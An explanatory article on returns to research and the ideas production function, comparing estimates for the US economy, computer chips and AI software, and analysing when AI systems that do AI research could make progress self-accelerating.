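# Returns to scale in AI and biotechnology research and their effect on technology races

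## What returns to research are and how they are measured

Returns to research are the gains in technology from a given amount of research effort. Economists have tried to measure them since the 1960s, mainly to learn why rich countries keep growing and whether that growth can last. They also matter for competition in artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, where firms and governments spend heavily to reach a capability before their rivals. Such competition is a technology race when a large part of the reward comes from arriving first or staying ahead.

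Suppose that one competitor in a race doubles its research effort, with twice as many scientists, twice the laboratory equipment or computing power, and twice as many AI systems doing research. Whether it makes twice the progress, or more or less than that, depends a good deal on how long one waits before measuring. It also depends on what "returns" means, since people use the word for four different things.

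"Returns to research" sometimes refers to the immediate effect of more effort. Doubling the staff will rarely double this year's discoveries, since some researchers will chase the same idea and others will wait for the same machine. The *parallel exponent*, written λ (lambda), is the percentage rise in the pace of discovery from 1 percent more effort at the same moment. When λ is below 1, research is concave in effort, meaning each addition brings less than the one before.

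People also speak of diminishing returns when a field gets harder as it advances. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and later teams need more people for the same percentage improvement. The *difficulty exponent*, β (beta), measures how fast this happens, and any value above 0 means ideas are getting harder to find. Dividing λ by β gives *returns to research* in the strict sense, written r, which is how many times the technology eventually doubles when research effort doubles and stays doubled.

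Large firms also have an advantage over small ones because they can spread the cost of a discovery over more sales. This helps a large drug company, for example, earn money from ideas. The advantage can hold even where doubling the number of researchers yields far less than twice as many discoveries. It is better called "economies of scale", and λ, β and r do not measure it.

### The ideas production function

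Most of the estimates rest on one equation, the ideas production function, in a form that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. He used it for total factor productivity (TFP), the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Others have since applied it to chips, crops and medicines. With R for research effort and A for the level of the technology, it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

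The constant θ only sets the units. If λ is 0.5, a team must quadruple its effort to double the pace of discovery. If β is 1, each time the technology doubles, the same effort yields half the percentage growth it did before. If β is 0, a research community of fixed size could keep up the same percentage growth forever, as Paul Romer assumed in his 1990 growth model.

Notation varies between papers. Jones wrote his equation for the absolute increase in A instead of the percentage increase, with an exponent φ (phi) on the existing stock of knowledge. His φ equals 1 minus β, so a φ of 1 corresponds to a β of 0, a φ of 0 to a β of 1, and a negative φ to a β above 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, uses λ and β as above but writes I for research effort.

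Getting r out of the equation takes two lines of algebra. On a path of *balanced growth* the technology grows at a constant rate, so the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant, and R^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. The growth rate of R^λ is λ times the growth rate of R, and the growth rate of A^β is β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

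Anyone with two time series can therefore estimate r by dividing one growth rate by the other. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and consider it good only for rough estimates. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) gives a version for the whole economy, in which long-run growth equals the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth of research effort. If effort stops growing, percentage growth eventually falls to zero.

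### A worked example

In a hypothetical field, effort grows by 10 percent a year and the technology by 20 percent, both compounded continuously. The ratio of technology growth to effort growth gives an r of 2, which is consistent with a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.25. The field's effort then doubles overnight and stays at twice its old path.

The pace rises at once by a factor of 2^0.5, or 41 percent, so the technology grows at about 28 percent a year. As the technology moves ahead of its old path, each further step gets harder and the pace drifts back towards 20 percent. Solving the equation puts the technology 8 percent ahead of the old path after one year, 83 percent ahead after ten, and at about three times the old path's level after thirty. The limit is four times the old path's level, which is the two doublings that an r of 2 implies.

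The example also shows how an r above 1 differs from a λ above 1. Doubling the effort at any given moment adds only 41 percent to the pace, even though r is 2, which sounds like increasing returns. If λ were above 1, researchers working at the same time would make one another more productive, and doubling their number would more than double the pace. That could happen even in a field with a low r. For example, r is only 0.4 when λ is 1.2 and β is 3.

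A ratio of growth rates cannot separate λ from β. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 also gives an r of 2, as does a λ of 0.2 with a β of 0.1. The three fields look identical on the balanced path. But if research effort doubles, the field where λ is 1 will have technology 20 percent ahead of its previous path after a year, while the field where λ is 0.2 will be only 3 percent ahead. λ therefore matters much more than r in a contest that lasts two or three years, but it is also harder to estimate.

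### The economy and the computer chip

The best-known estimates come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, and tracked it over decades in various industries, products and firms. They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay would not be counted as more research effort.

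The main estimates use λ = 1. Research productivity is then proportional to A^(−β), so β equals the rate at which research productivity declines divided by the rate at which the technology grows.

For the US economy as a whole, effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth slowed. Research productivity fell by about 5.1 percent a year. With TFP growing at roughly 1.6 percent on average, β comes out at about 3.1 and r at about 0.32. (Dividing TFP growth by effort growth directly gives a little under 0.4. The two figures would agree if growth had been constant, which it wasn't.)

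Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They found that the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Returns to chip research are nonetheless high, with β only about 0.2 and r about 5.

| | US economy (TFP) | Chips (transistors per chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the technology, per year | about 1.6% | about 35% |
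| Growth of research effort, per year | about 4.3% | about 7% |
| β, with λ set to 1 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| r | 0.32 | 5 |
| Time for the technology to double | about 43 years | about 2 years |
| Effort needed to keep the growth rate steady after one doubling | 8.6 times as much | 15% more |

The last two rows show how both fields can need ever more researchers and still differ so much. Each doubling of chip density makes the next one only slightly harder, by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15 percent. But chip density doubles every two years, and adding 15 percent more researchers each time leads to an 18-fold increase over four decades. TFP takes four decades to double, and that doubling makes further growth far harder, by a factor of 2^3.1. The number of researchers is therefore a poor guide to r. The chip industry had to expand its research faster than the economy did, but it got about fifteen times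 as many doublings of output from each doubling of research effort.

Some of that gap comes from the choice of units. If chips were measured by something that rises with the square root of the transistor count, the growth rate would be half as high and r would be 2.5 instead of 5, even though the engineers had done the same work. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing units in which exponential growth of effort should eventually give exponential growth of A, but more than one unit can meet that condition. Doubling the transistors on a chip is also a much smaller change than doubling the output from every worker and machine in a country, so the figures of 5 and 0.32 are not on a common scale. Both cases have a β above 0, and Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling in their crop and medical cases too.

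### What can go wrong in the measurement

Effort is often the harder of the two series to measure. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, for which good historical data exist. They gave up because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall, and they could not build a series of all the relevant research. Erdil and colleagues, who quote this account, list other possible errors. For example, an analyst who measures effort by counting researchers may miss the growing computing power they use for experiments. If the missing input grew faster than the measured one, the estimate of r is too high.

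Estimates also depend on which researchers are counted. For progress in computer chess, one could count only the people who work on the best chess engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nobody, so counting it gives a lower r. If research input is measured by spending instead, doubling the budget of an already large field partly bids up salaries, and the extra people it brings in may be less able than those already there. Dividing by wages corrects for the higher salaries but not for the difference in ability.

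Research output is also hard to measure, especially as TFP, which nobody observes directly. Economists calculate TFP growth as the part of output growth that labour and capital leave unexplained, so the estimate depends on the model. If some growth came from moving workers and capital to better uses, as Jones allows in one of his later models, less is attributed to ideas and r falls. The result also depends on assumptions about schooling and labour's share of income. For China, the GDP figures are also disputed.

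Statistical methods can use more of the data than two average growth rates do, and they can allow for noise and sudden jumps. The chess engine Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added neural networks, and a growth ratio would depend heavily on whether the chosen period included that year. But better statistics can't make up for a poor measure of effort. Erdil and colleagues propose, as a minimum test, that a model that includes research effort should fit the data significantly better than one with λ fixed at 0, where effort makes no difference. They report that often no measure of effort passes. This doesn't show that research is useless, because effort and technology both tend to rise smoothly over time, and such data contain little information about how technology would have changed if effort had followed a different path.

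### Duplicated effort and the stock of knowledge

Many economists have tried to estimate the two exponents separately, usually by regression on data for countries, industries or firms. Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira have pooled the results in two meta-analyses. One of these, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (2018), covers the effect of past knowledge on new knowledge, which is Jones's φ. The pooled studies point to weakly diminishing returns, with φ somewhat below 1 and β small but above 0.

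The other meta-analysis, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, working paper 2018, journal version 2020), concerns λ. "Stepping on toes" is economists' term for researchers getting in one another's way. Erdil and colleagues summarize the paper as finding fairly strong diminishing returns to current effort. That puts λ well below 1, so a competitor that suddenly doubles its effort should expect much less than double the pace.

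A small β seems hard to reconcile with the 3.1 that Bloom and his co-authors found for the US economy. Part of the difference comes from their choice to set λ to 1. Their data fix only the ratio r = λ/β, at 0.32, so a lower λ lowers β in proportion. If λ is 0.5, β is about 1.6. But for β to be 0.3, λ would have to be about 0.1, which is very low even if researchers duplicate one another's work. The rest of the difference probably comes from the output measure, since studies in this literature often count patents, while Bloom and his co-authors used TFP growth.

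These values of λ also describe whole industries or countries, where some of the duplication is between rivals who keep their work secret. A single laboratory that coordinates its staff might do better than the average, or worse if its people all share the same machines and hunches.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Not everyone accepts that β is above 0. In growth models that Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto and Alwyn Young published in the late 1990s, a larger economy has more products, and its researchers spread out over them. If an economy goes from twenty researchers on ten products to forty on twenty, each product still has two researchers and improves at the same rate as before. Total research effort doubles and the growth rate stays the same, even though ideas have not become harder to find.

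Aggregate data fit both these models and Jones's, but the choice between them matters for policy. *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017) points out that a research subsidy can change the long-run growth rate in these models but cannot in a model like Jones's.

This is why Bloom and his co-authors measured research on single products. If new product lines fully explained the rise in research effort, effort on any one line should stay roughly constant while the line improves at a steady rate, but on chips it rose 18-fold. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economist Matt Clancy reads their evidence as showing a striking regularity across varied domains, that each further improvement takes more R&D than the last.

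Their answer is a good reply to the claim that effort per product is constant, but a weaker measure of β for technology in general. They could only study cases where a research series matched a single output, and those tend to be long-established lines, where the easy gains are most likely to be gone. When researchers abandon an old line for a new one, the new line's rapid early progress falls outside such a case study. That progress should show up in TFP, where the estimate of β is high, but TFP has the problems described above.

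Firm-level data more directly challenge the claim that ideas have become much harder to find. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) uses confidential US Census Bureau records to study manufacturing firms from 1976 to 2018. It finds that the percentage gain in productivity from 1 percent more R&D rose sharply, and so did the return on an extra dollar of R&D. If ideas had become much harder to find, a given amount of R&D should have done less for a firm's productivity over time.

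Ando and colleagues attribute the fact that growth still stayed flat to rivalry. They argue that competitors' R&D has also become more effective, so a firm's innovations go out of date sooner and its stock of useful knowledge builds up more slowly, which partly cancels the gains. However, their elasticity relates one firm's productivity to its own R&D, so it is neither λ nor r for a whole technology. A firm can also gain by taking business from a rival without adding much to what the industry as a whole can do. The finding therefore rules out a collapse in the effect of R&D on the firm that pays for it, but doesn't determine β for the industry.

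*Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of a study of patenting by all US firms over 45 years. The study found that patents per unit of R&D have risen on average. The percentage rise in patents from 1 percent more R&D has been flat or rising, and a firm's labour productivity grows with its patenting about as reliably as before.

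This conflicts with Bloom and his co-authors less than the title suggests. The number of ideas per researcher can stay constant even while constant percentage growth needs ever more researchers. This happens if every idea adds the same absolute amount to A, because each new idea is then a smaller percentage of a growing total. In the equation, β is exactly 1 in this case. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas, because changes in patent law alter how many patents a firm files for the same discoveries. Such changes may explain some of the rise in patents per dollar of R&D.

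## Estimates of returns to AI software research

In AI, the technology level A is usually algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. If a new training method reaches last year's test score with half the computing power, A has doubled. Researchers define efficiency similarly for other software, for example by how much less time a solver needs for the same problem. Unlike TFP, efficiency can be measured directly by anyone who runs an old program and a new one on the same machine.

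Researchers have measured effort by the number of authors, papers, company staff or experiments, and by spending on salaries and computing power. Estimates of r for software range from a little below 1 to about 4, and much of this variation comes from the choice of effort measure.

Most of the debate is about whether r is above or below 1. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency would double the amount of research those chips could do. Progress would then accelerate if r were above 1.

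### A chess engine with good records

Erdil and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to estimate r for software. Their best data come from Stockfish, the open-source chess engine. Its developers publish the number of tests of proposed changes they complete each day and estimates of how much stronger each version is in Elo points, the rating scale for chess players.

Erdil and colleagues converted ratings into efficiency using a scaling relation from the Stockfish project, in which a gain of about 99 Elo points is equivalent to doubling the engine's computing time. This gave them 255 observations of A from 2013 to 2024. They measured effort by the daily number of tests.

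They then fitted a rearranged form of the ideas production function. Between two dates t₁ and t₂, A^β should rise in proportion to R^λ added up over the time in between:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β × θ × (sum of R^λ from t₁ to t₂)

Actual progress deviates from this path, so the model includes random noise that allows for rare large jumps like the one in 2020. The estimates of λ and β are the values that make the observed sequence of ratings most probable.

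Chess data allow separate estimates of λ and β because testing and efficiency did not rise closely together. In the US economy data, the corresponding two series have a correlation of 0.974. By Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb, the 66 yearly observations therefore provide only about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

The fit gives a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. Doubling the number of tests would therefore raise the pace of improvement by about 31 percent. The ratio r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so it is probably below 1 but could be slightly above it.

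Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55 percent a year) by that of testing (23 percent) instead gives an r of 2.4. This ratio is misleading because Stockfish was not on a balanced path. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain only about 19 percent annual growth in efficiency. Efficiency grew much faster than that, presumably because easy gains remained, and the jump in 2020 helped. Dividing the growth rates assumes that this pace is permanent. Several later estimates for language models are also growth ratios, and they could be wrong by a similar factor.

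The chess estimate also has problems. Including effort in the model significantly improves its fit to the chess data (p = 0.004), though not to the US productivity data. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted models with and without effort to the first 80 percent of the chess data and compared them on the rest, including effort helped only slightly. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, which would make testing look more effective than it is. Correcting for this would require a variable that affects how much developers test but is unrelated to how promising the research looks, and the team found none. A count of tests also leaves out the time developers spend thinking of changes to try.

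### Four fields with one growth rate each

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, taken from earlier studies. They measured effort by the number of different authors who published on each topic, using OpenAlex, a database of academic papers.

A single growth rate cannot determine several parameters, so they used Bayesian inference. They started from a very broad prior for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on the one observation. These were the results:

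- In computer vision, training efficiency doubled every 9 months from 2012 to 2022, while the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. The median estimate of r is 1.44, with a 90 percent interval from 0.82 to 2.42.
- In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, A is sample efficiency, meaning how little practice the program needs. It doubled every 11 months from 2015 to 2019. The median is 1.58, and the interval runs from 0.46 to 3.67.
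- SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Their efficiency doubled about every two years from 1997 to 2018, and the median r is 3.54, with an interval from 1.28 to 6.90.
- Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Its solvers became nine times as efficient in 20 years. The median is 1.08 and the interval 0.25 to 3.10.

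The efficiency of vision software doubled about eight times as fast as that of linear programming software, but its r is only a third higher because the number of vision researchers also grew much faster.

The SAT figure is the highest, and the only one with an interval entirely above 1, but it is based on weak data. The source study concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the two-year doubling of Moore's Law to get a doubling time for the algorithms. They also note that progress was much faster than this on some SAT problems and much slower on others.

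The four intervals are surprisingly far narrower than the prior after a single observation, and much of the narrowing comes from the model's assumptions. One data point is not enough to test whether the model fits. The separate exponents also look implausible. The median λ is above 1 in all four fields, and in SAT solving it is 2.1, which would mean that doubling the number of authors more than quadruples the pace of discovery. Erdil and colleagues give wide intervals for these exponents, so only the ratio is of much use.

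Epoch AI's plain-language summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives most weight to the chess estimate because its data are the best. It also warns that the vision and reinforcement learning estimates measure the wrong kind of efficiency for the scenario in which AI systems do the research. How many AI systems can do research on a given set of chips depends on the computation needed to run a trained model. The vision data measure the computation needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a model needs.

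### The argument that r is above 1

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reach a more confident conclusion from mostly the same numbers in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. When research effort has grown exponentially for a long time, its cumulative total grows at the same rate, so their figures are comparable with the others.

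Eth and Davidson consider vision the best guide among the five fields because it is closest to modern AI. Giving vision the most weight puts r at about 1.4, while giving the most weight to chess, the field with the best data, puts r at about 0.8. Neither choice is obviously wrong. Chess engines are mature programs that a community improves in small steps, which is not much like how language models are developed, but the vision estimate is based on one growth rate and a count of authors.

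Eth and Davidson add a sixth estimate, for algorithms in general. A survey of many families of algorithms found that the median family improved by 28 percent a year on large problems. US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7 percent a year between 1970 and 2014, so r would be about 4. They advise treating this number with particular caution. Close to half of the families in the survey had barely improved, so a slightly different selection of algorithms could have produced a median, and an r, near zero. Most people with programming jobs also do no research on algorithms.

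Forethought then raises the estimates to account for gains they leave out. Developers can improve a finished model by fine-tuning it on extra examples, writing better prompts, and giving it tools and supporting software. They can also make it run faster. Eth and Davidson think these gains, which multiply with those from better training, could raise r by up to a factor of 2. They allow up to another factor of 2 for new abilities that efficiency measures do not capture. Their best guess for r is then roughly 1 to 4.

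Both factors are judgements rather than measurements. They are also right only if the measure of research effort already includes the people and computing power behind the extra gains. Otherwise, the adjusted figures include the extra output but leave out some of the research that produced it.

A range of 1 to 4 would still be lower than Davidson's earlier estimate of 5 to 7 for computer chips. It applies to a period in which researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, but Eth and Davidson lower their guess to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing. They also expect r to fall eventually, as software approaches the limits of what a given set of chips can do. Their case for an r above 1 is therefore much stronger for the past than for a future without hardware growth, the situation that concerns them most.

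### Poor data on language models

None of these estimates covers language models directly. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried to produce one that does in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a November 2025 newsletter post in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collection. They applied the Bayesian method to vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. The central estimate was above 1 in all three and highest for language models, but the intervals were wide and, taken together, included values above and below 1.

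Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by staff and computing power at a single company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. To combine the two, they assumed that a firm in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to how much it contributes. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 1 billion dollars on research computing and 700 million on salaries, so computing was 59 percent of the total. A fuller accounting gave about 75 percent, so they used two thirds as computing's share.

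With these weights, OpenAI's effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. They assumed algorithmic efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, which gives an r of roughly 0.96. If computing power for experiments could not grow, only labour, with its one-third weight, would count, and all their estimates would fall below 1.

Ho and Whitfill explain why neither measure of effort is good. Ideas often come from outside the field or company that uses them. For example, language models depend on residual connections, a way of passing information around a layer of the network, and much of the inspiration for them came from computer vision. A count of papers on language omits that work, and a count of OpenAI's staff omits the academics whose ideas the company uses.

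Ho and Whitfill think academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r. But it is unclear which academic research to count, because most vision papers contributed nothing to language models and some academic ideas may not work at the scale of the largest systems.

Papers are also a poor measure of research effort because many people at AI companies train models without publishing, and a company that decided to keep its results secret would appear to have cut its research. Counts of authors and papers leave out computing power, which has grown faster than staff at OpenAI, so estimates of r based on these counts are probably too high. Because staff and computing power rose together, it is hard to tell from the historical record what more staff would have achieved with the same computers.

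The output data have a similar weakness. Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for language models, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. Progress may instead have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

### How fast AI software improves

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the largest source of disagreement about r for language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main estimates, which cover different parts of the training process.

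The most widely used estimate of the gain in training efficiency is about 3-fold a year, from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, from 2012 to 2023. Efficiency doubled about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Parker Whitfill and colleagues put the gain at 3.5-fold a year in 2025 for the whole training process.

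Forethought uses a doubling time of 6 months, which is 4-fold growth a year. This is a compromise between the 8-month doubling time for pre-training and the roughly 4 months it takes for the price of running a model of fixed ability to halve. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins have also lowered that price, so the 4-month figure overstates software progress.

Ho gave a much higher figure in February 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess for all training, including the later stages that produce reasoning models, is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This is a personal judgement from scattered evidence, because too few companies disclose how much computing power they use for these later stages to allow a direct estimate.

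Researchers commonly estimate these rates in two ways. One is to choose a level of performance and measure how quickly the computing power needed to reach it falls. Each trend depends on a handful of models, and some are implausibly steep, at 30,000-fold a year or more. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to computing power and release date, which uses more data but requires stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 analysis, for instance, assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated.

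With either method, analysts often have to guess how much computing power a model used, and tests become too easy within a few years. The error bars on published pre-training rates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

Ho still considers "several times per year" a reasonable summary, and simpler comparisons support this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a broad multiple-choice test with the same amount of training computing power, which suggests an annual gain of 2-fold to 5-fold. Cunningham and colleagues add that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This second comparison covers only a small, old model, and progress appears to depend on the scale of computing.

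### From growth rates to r

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Recent data on AI companies roughly suggest that research effort grows 3-fold a year, which is about 1.6 doublings. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year, which is about 3.3 doublings, then r is about 2.1.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the rate covers | r if effort grows 3-fold a year |
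|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pre-training of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole training process | 1.1 |
| 4-fold | A compromise between training and running costs | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | All training, including later stages (best guess) | 2.1 |

The first two rows come from a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. Ho's 80 percent interval alone would put r between 0.6 and 3.6.

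Cunningham and colleagues use the third row and arrive at an r of 1, in what they describe as a very rough calibration. The result is exactly 1 partly because of rounding. For labour they use growth in total staff at leading laboratories, estimated at 2-fold to 3-fold a year, and take the top of that range. For experiments they use growth in the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, as if every laboratory's research computing had grown at that rate.

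These estimates leave out the computing power that laboratories use to run AI research assistants, because no spending data exist. It was probably a small input until recently. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this computing power has become a large part of research, effort is now growing much faster than 3-fold a year.

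The calculation also combines an efficiency figure averaged over 2012 to 2023 with staff data that come mostly from after 2022. If efficiency grew 3-fold a year, r would be 1.6 with effort growing 2-fold a year and 0.8 with effort growing 4-fold. The calculation assumes balanced growth as well, an assumption that was badly wrong for Stockfish.

The higher efficiency rates may lead to overestimates of r because of training data. Ho thinks better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the progress. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, but none of the effort measures above include this spending. If it has grown faster than 3-fold a year, combining a 10-fold efficiency gain with 3-fold growth in effort gives too high an estimate of r. Conversely, using an efficiency rate that covers only pre-training gives too low an estimate if the staff count includes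 people who work on later stages.

| Source | Domain | Method and measure of effort | r | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine | Maximum likelihood; tests per day | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | Testing may respond to promising ideas; unlike most AI research |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Bayesian; authors | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | One observation; computing power left out |
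| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Bayesian; authors | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | One observation; measures practice needed, not computing power |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Bayesian; authors | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | Doubling time inferred from Moore's Law |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Bayesian; authors | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | One observation; far from modern AI |
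| Forethought | Algorithms in general | Growth ratio; programming jobs and degrees | About 4 | Median family barely above those with no progress |
| Forethought | AI software | Judgement based on the figures above | 1 to 4; 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware | Adjustments not measured |
| Ho and Whitfill | Vision, reinforcement learning, language models | Bayesian; papers | Central estimates above 1 | Misses unpublished work and imported ideas |
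| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Growth ratio; OpenAI staff and computing power | About 0.96 | One company; outside research left out |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Growth ratio; staff and chips | About 1 | Rounded inputs from different periods |

The estimates in the table are not fully independent. Forethought's range builds on Erdil and colleagues' estimates, and Ho worked on both those estimates and the later ones for language models. The estimates in the last two rows agree mainly because both use an assumed efficiency growth rate of about 3-fold a year, and both would rise to around 2 if the true rate were 10-fold. Together, the estimates make an r far below 0.5 or far above 4 look unlikely for the past decade of AI software, but they do not show whether r was above 1.

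### Experiments that could narrow the range

More historical data of the same kind would help only a little, since staff, computing power and efficiency have risen together. Companies could still improve the estimates by publishing their research spending by type of input and the computing power behind recent models, both of which Cunningham and colleagues ask for.

Ho and Whitfill favour experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. They would also test how much of past progress came from better data, and whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying both labour and computing power at random. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI agents as a cheaper substitute. It would be cheaper still to ask research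 managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

A short experiment with randomly assigned budgets would mostly measure λ, the immediate effect of more effort. Estimating r also requires β, which measures how quickly further gains get harder, so researchers would need to follow the same software for longer. One experiment could measure both by giving many groups of AI agents the same training program to keep improving, with randomly assigned budgets of agent time and computing power. Differences in the groups' initial pace would show λ, and the slowdown within each group as its program improved would show β. Keeping computing power fixed for some groups while increasing their agent time would test whether labour alone can sustain progress.

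Such an experiment would have to use small models, because a full-scale test costs as much as training a leading system. AI agents may also run out of good ideas sooner than people do. If so, the measured β would be too high for human research but might be about right for research that AI systems do on their own.

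## Whether AI that does AI research speeds itself up

AI systems now do part of the research that improves them, which creates a feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that improves algorithms. Other technologies have similar loops. For example, engineers design new computer chips with software that runs on existing chips, yet chip research has still needed more and more people.

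The loop produces *self-sustaining acceleration* if progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. A dramatic version is often called an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. But each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so progress could slow even if AI did all the research.

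### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition by tracing the effect of a small improvement around the feedback loop. The condition depends on r and two responses. The capability response, c, is the percentage rise in AI capability from a 1 percent increase in algorithmic efficiency. The effort response, u, is the percentage rise in total research effort from a 1 percent increase in capability.

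Suppose that algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. Capability then rises by c percent, and research effort by u × c percent. By the ideas production function, the extra effort raises the pace of discovery by λ × u × c percent. The improvement also makes further ideas harder to find, which lowers the pace by β percent. Progress therefore speeds up if λ × u × c is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition:

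r × u × c > 1

The left side measures the strength of the loop. If it equals 1, the technology improves at a constant percentage rate. If it is below 1, the technology still improves, but more and more slowly unless people or chips are added.

If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, u × c would equal 1 and the condition would become r > 1, which is the threshold used in the debate about software returns. While people still do much of the work, u has to be estimated separately.

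### A calibration with the Epoch Capabilities Index

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds as many points as tripling the computing power used for training. In Epoch's data, tripling computing power goes with a gain of about 7 points. This corresponds to a c of 6.5 if one point counts as one unit on a logarithmic scale.

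With r at 1, u must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index has to add more than about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive models from the AI company Anthropic, differ by one point, so adopting the newer model would have to raise the company's research productivity by that much.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the gains that Anthropic's staff report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey published in 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56, well below 1. To reach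 the threshold, research effort would have had to increase about 12-fold over those 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from the staff's own estimates, and technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4-fold to 2-fold. Labour is also only one input to research. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may still wait as long for an experiment to finish. If labour has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

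Spending data offer another way to estimate u. In a simple model, u equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI, multiplied by a factor for how much a more capable model adds to each unit of computing power. Older studies put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3 per point, so u could reach 0.15 only if running AI took up at least half of the research budget. Companies do not publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think they still spend little on running AI compared with staff and experiments.

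However, u is probably rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models could do almost no useful research. An average over 16 points could therefore understate the effect of the latest point. The result also depends heavily on r. Ho's best guess for all training is that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, which would make r about 2.1 instead of 1.

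| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Rise per point | Strength of the loop if r = 1 | Strength of the loop if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 3% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
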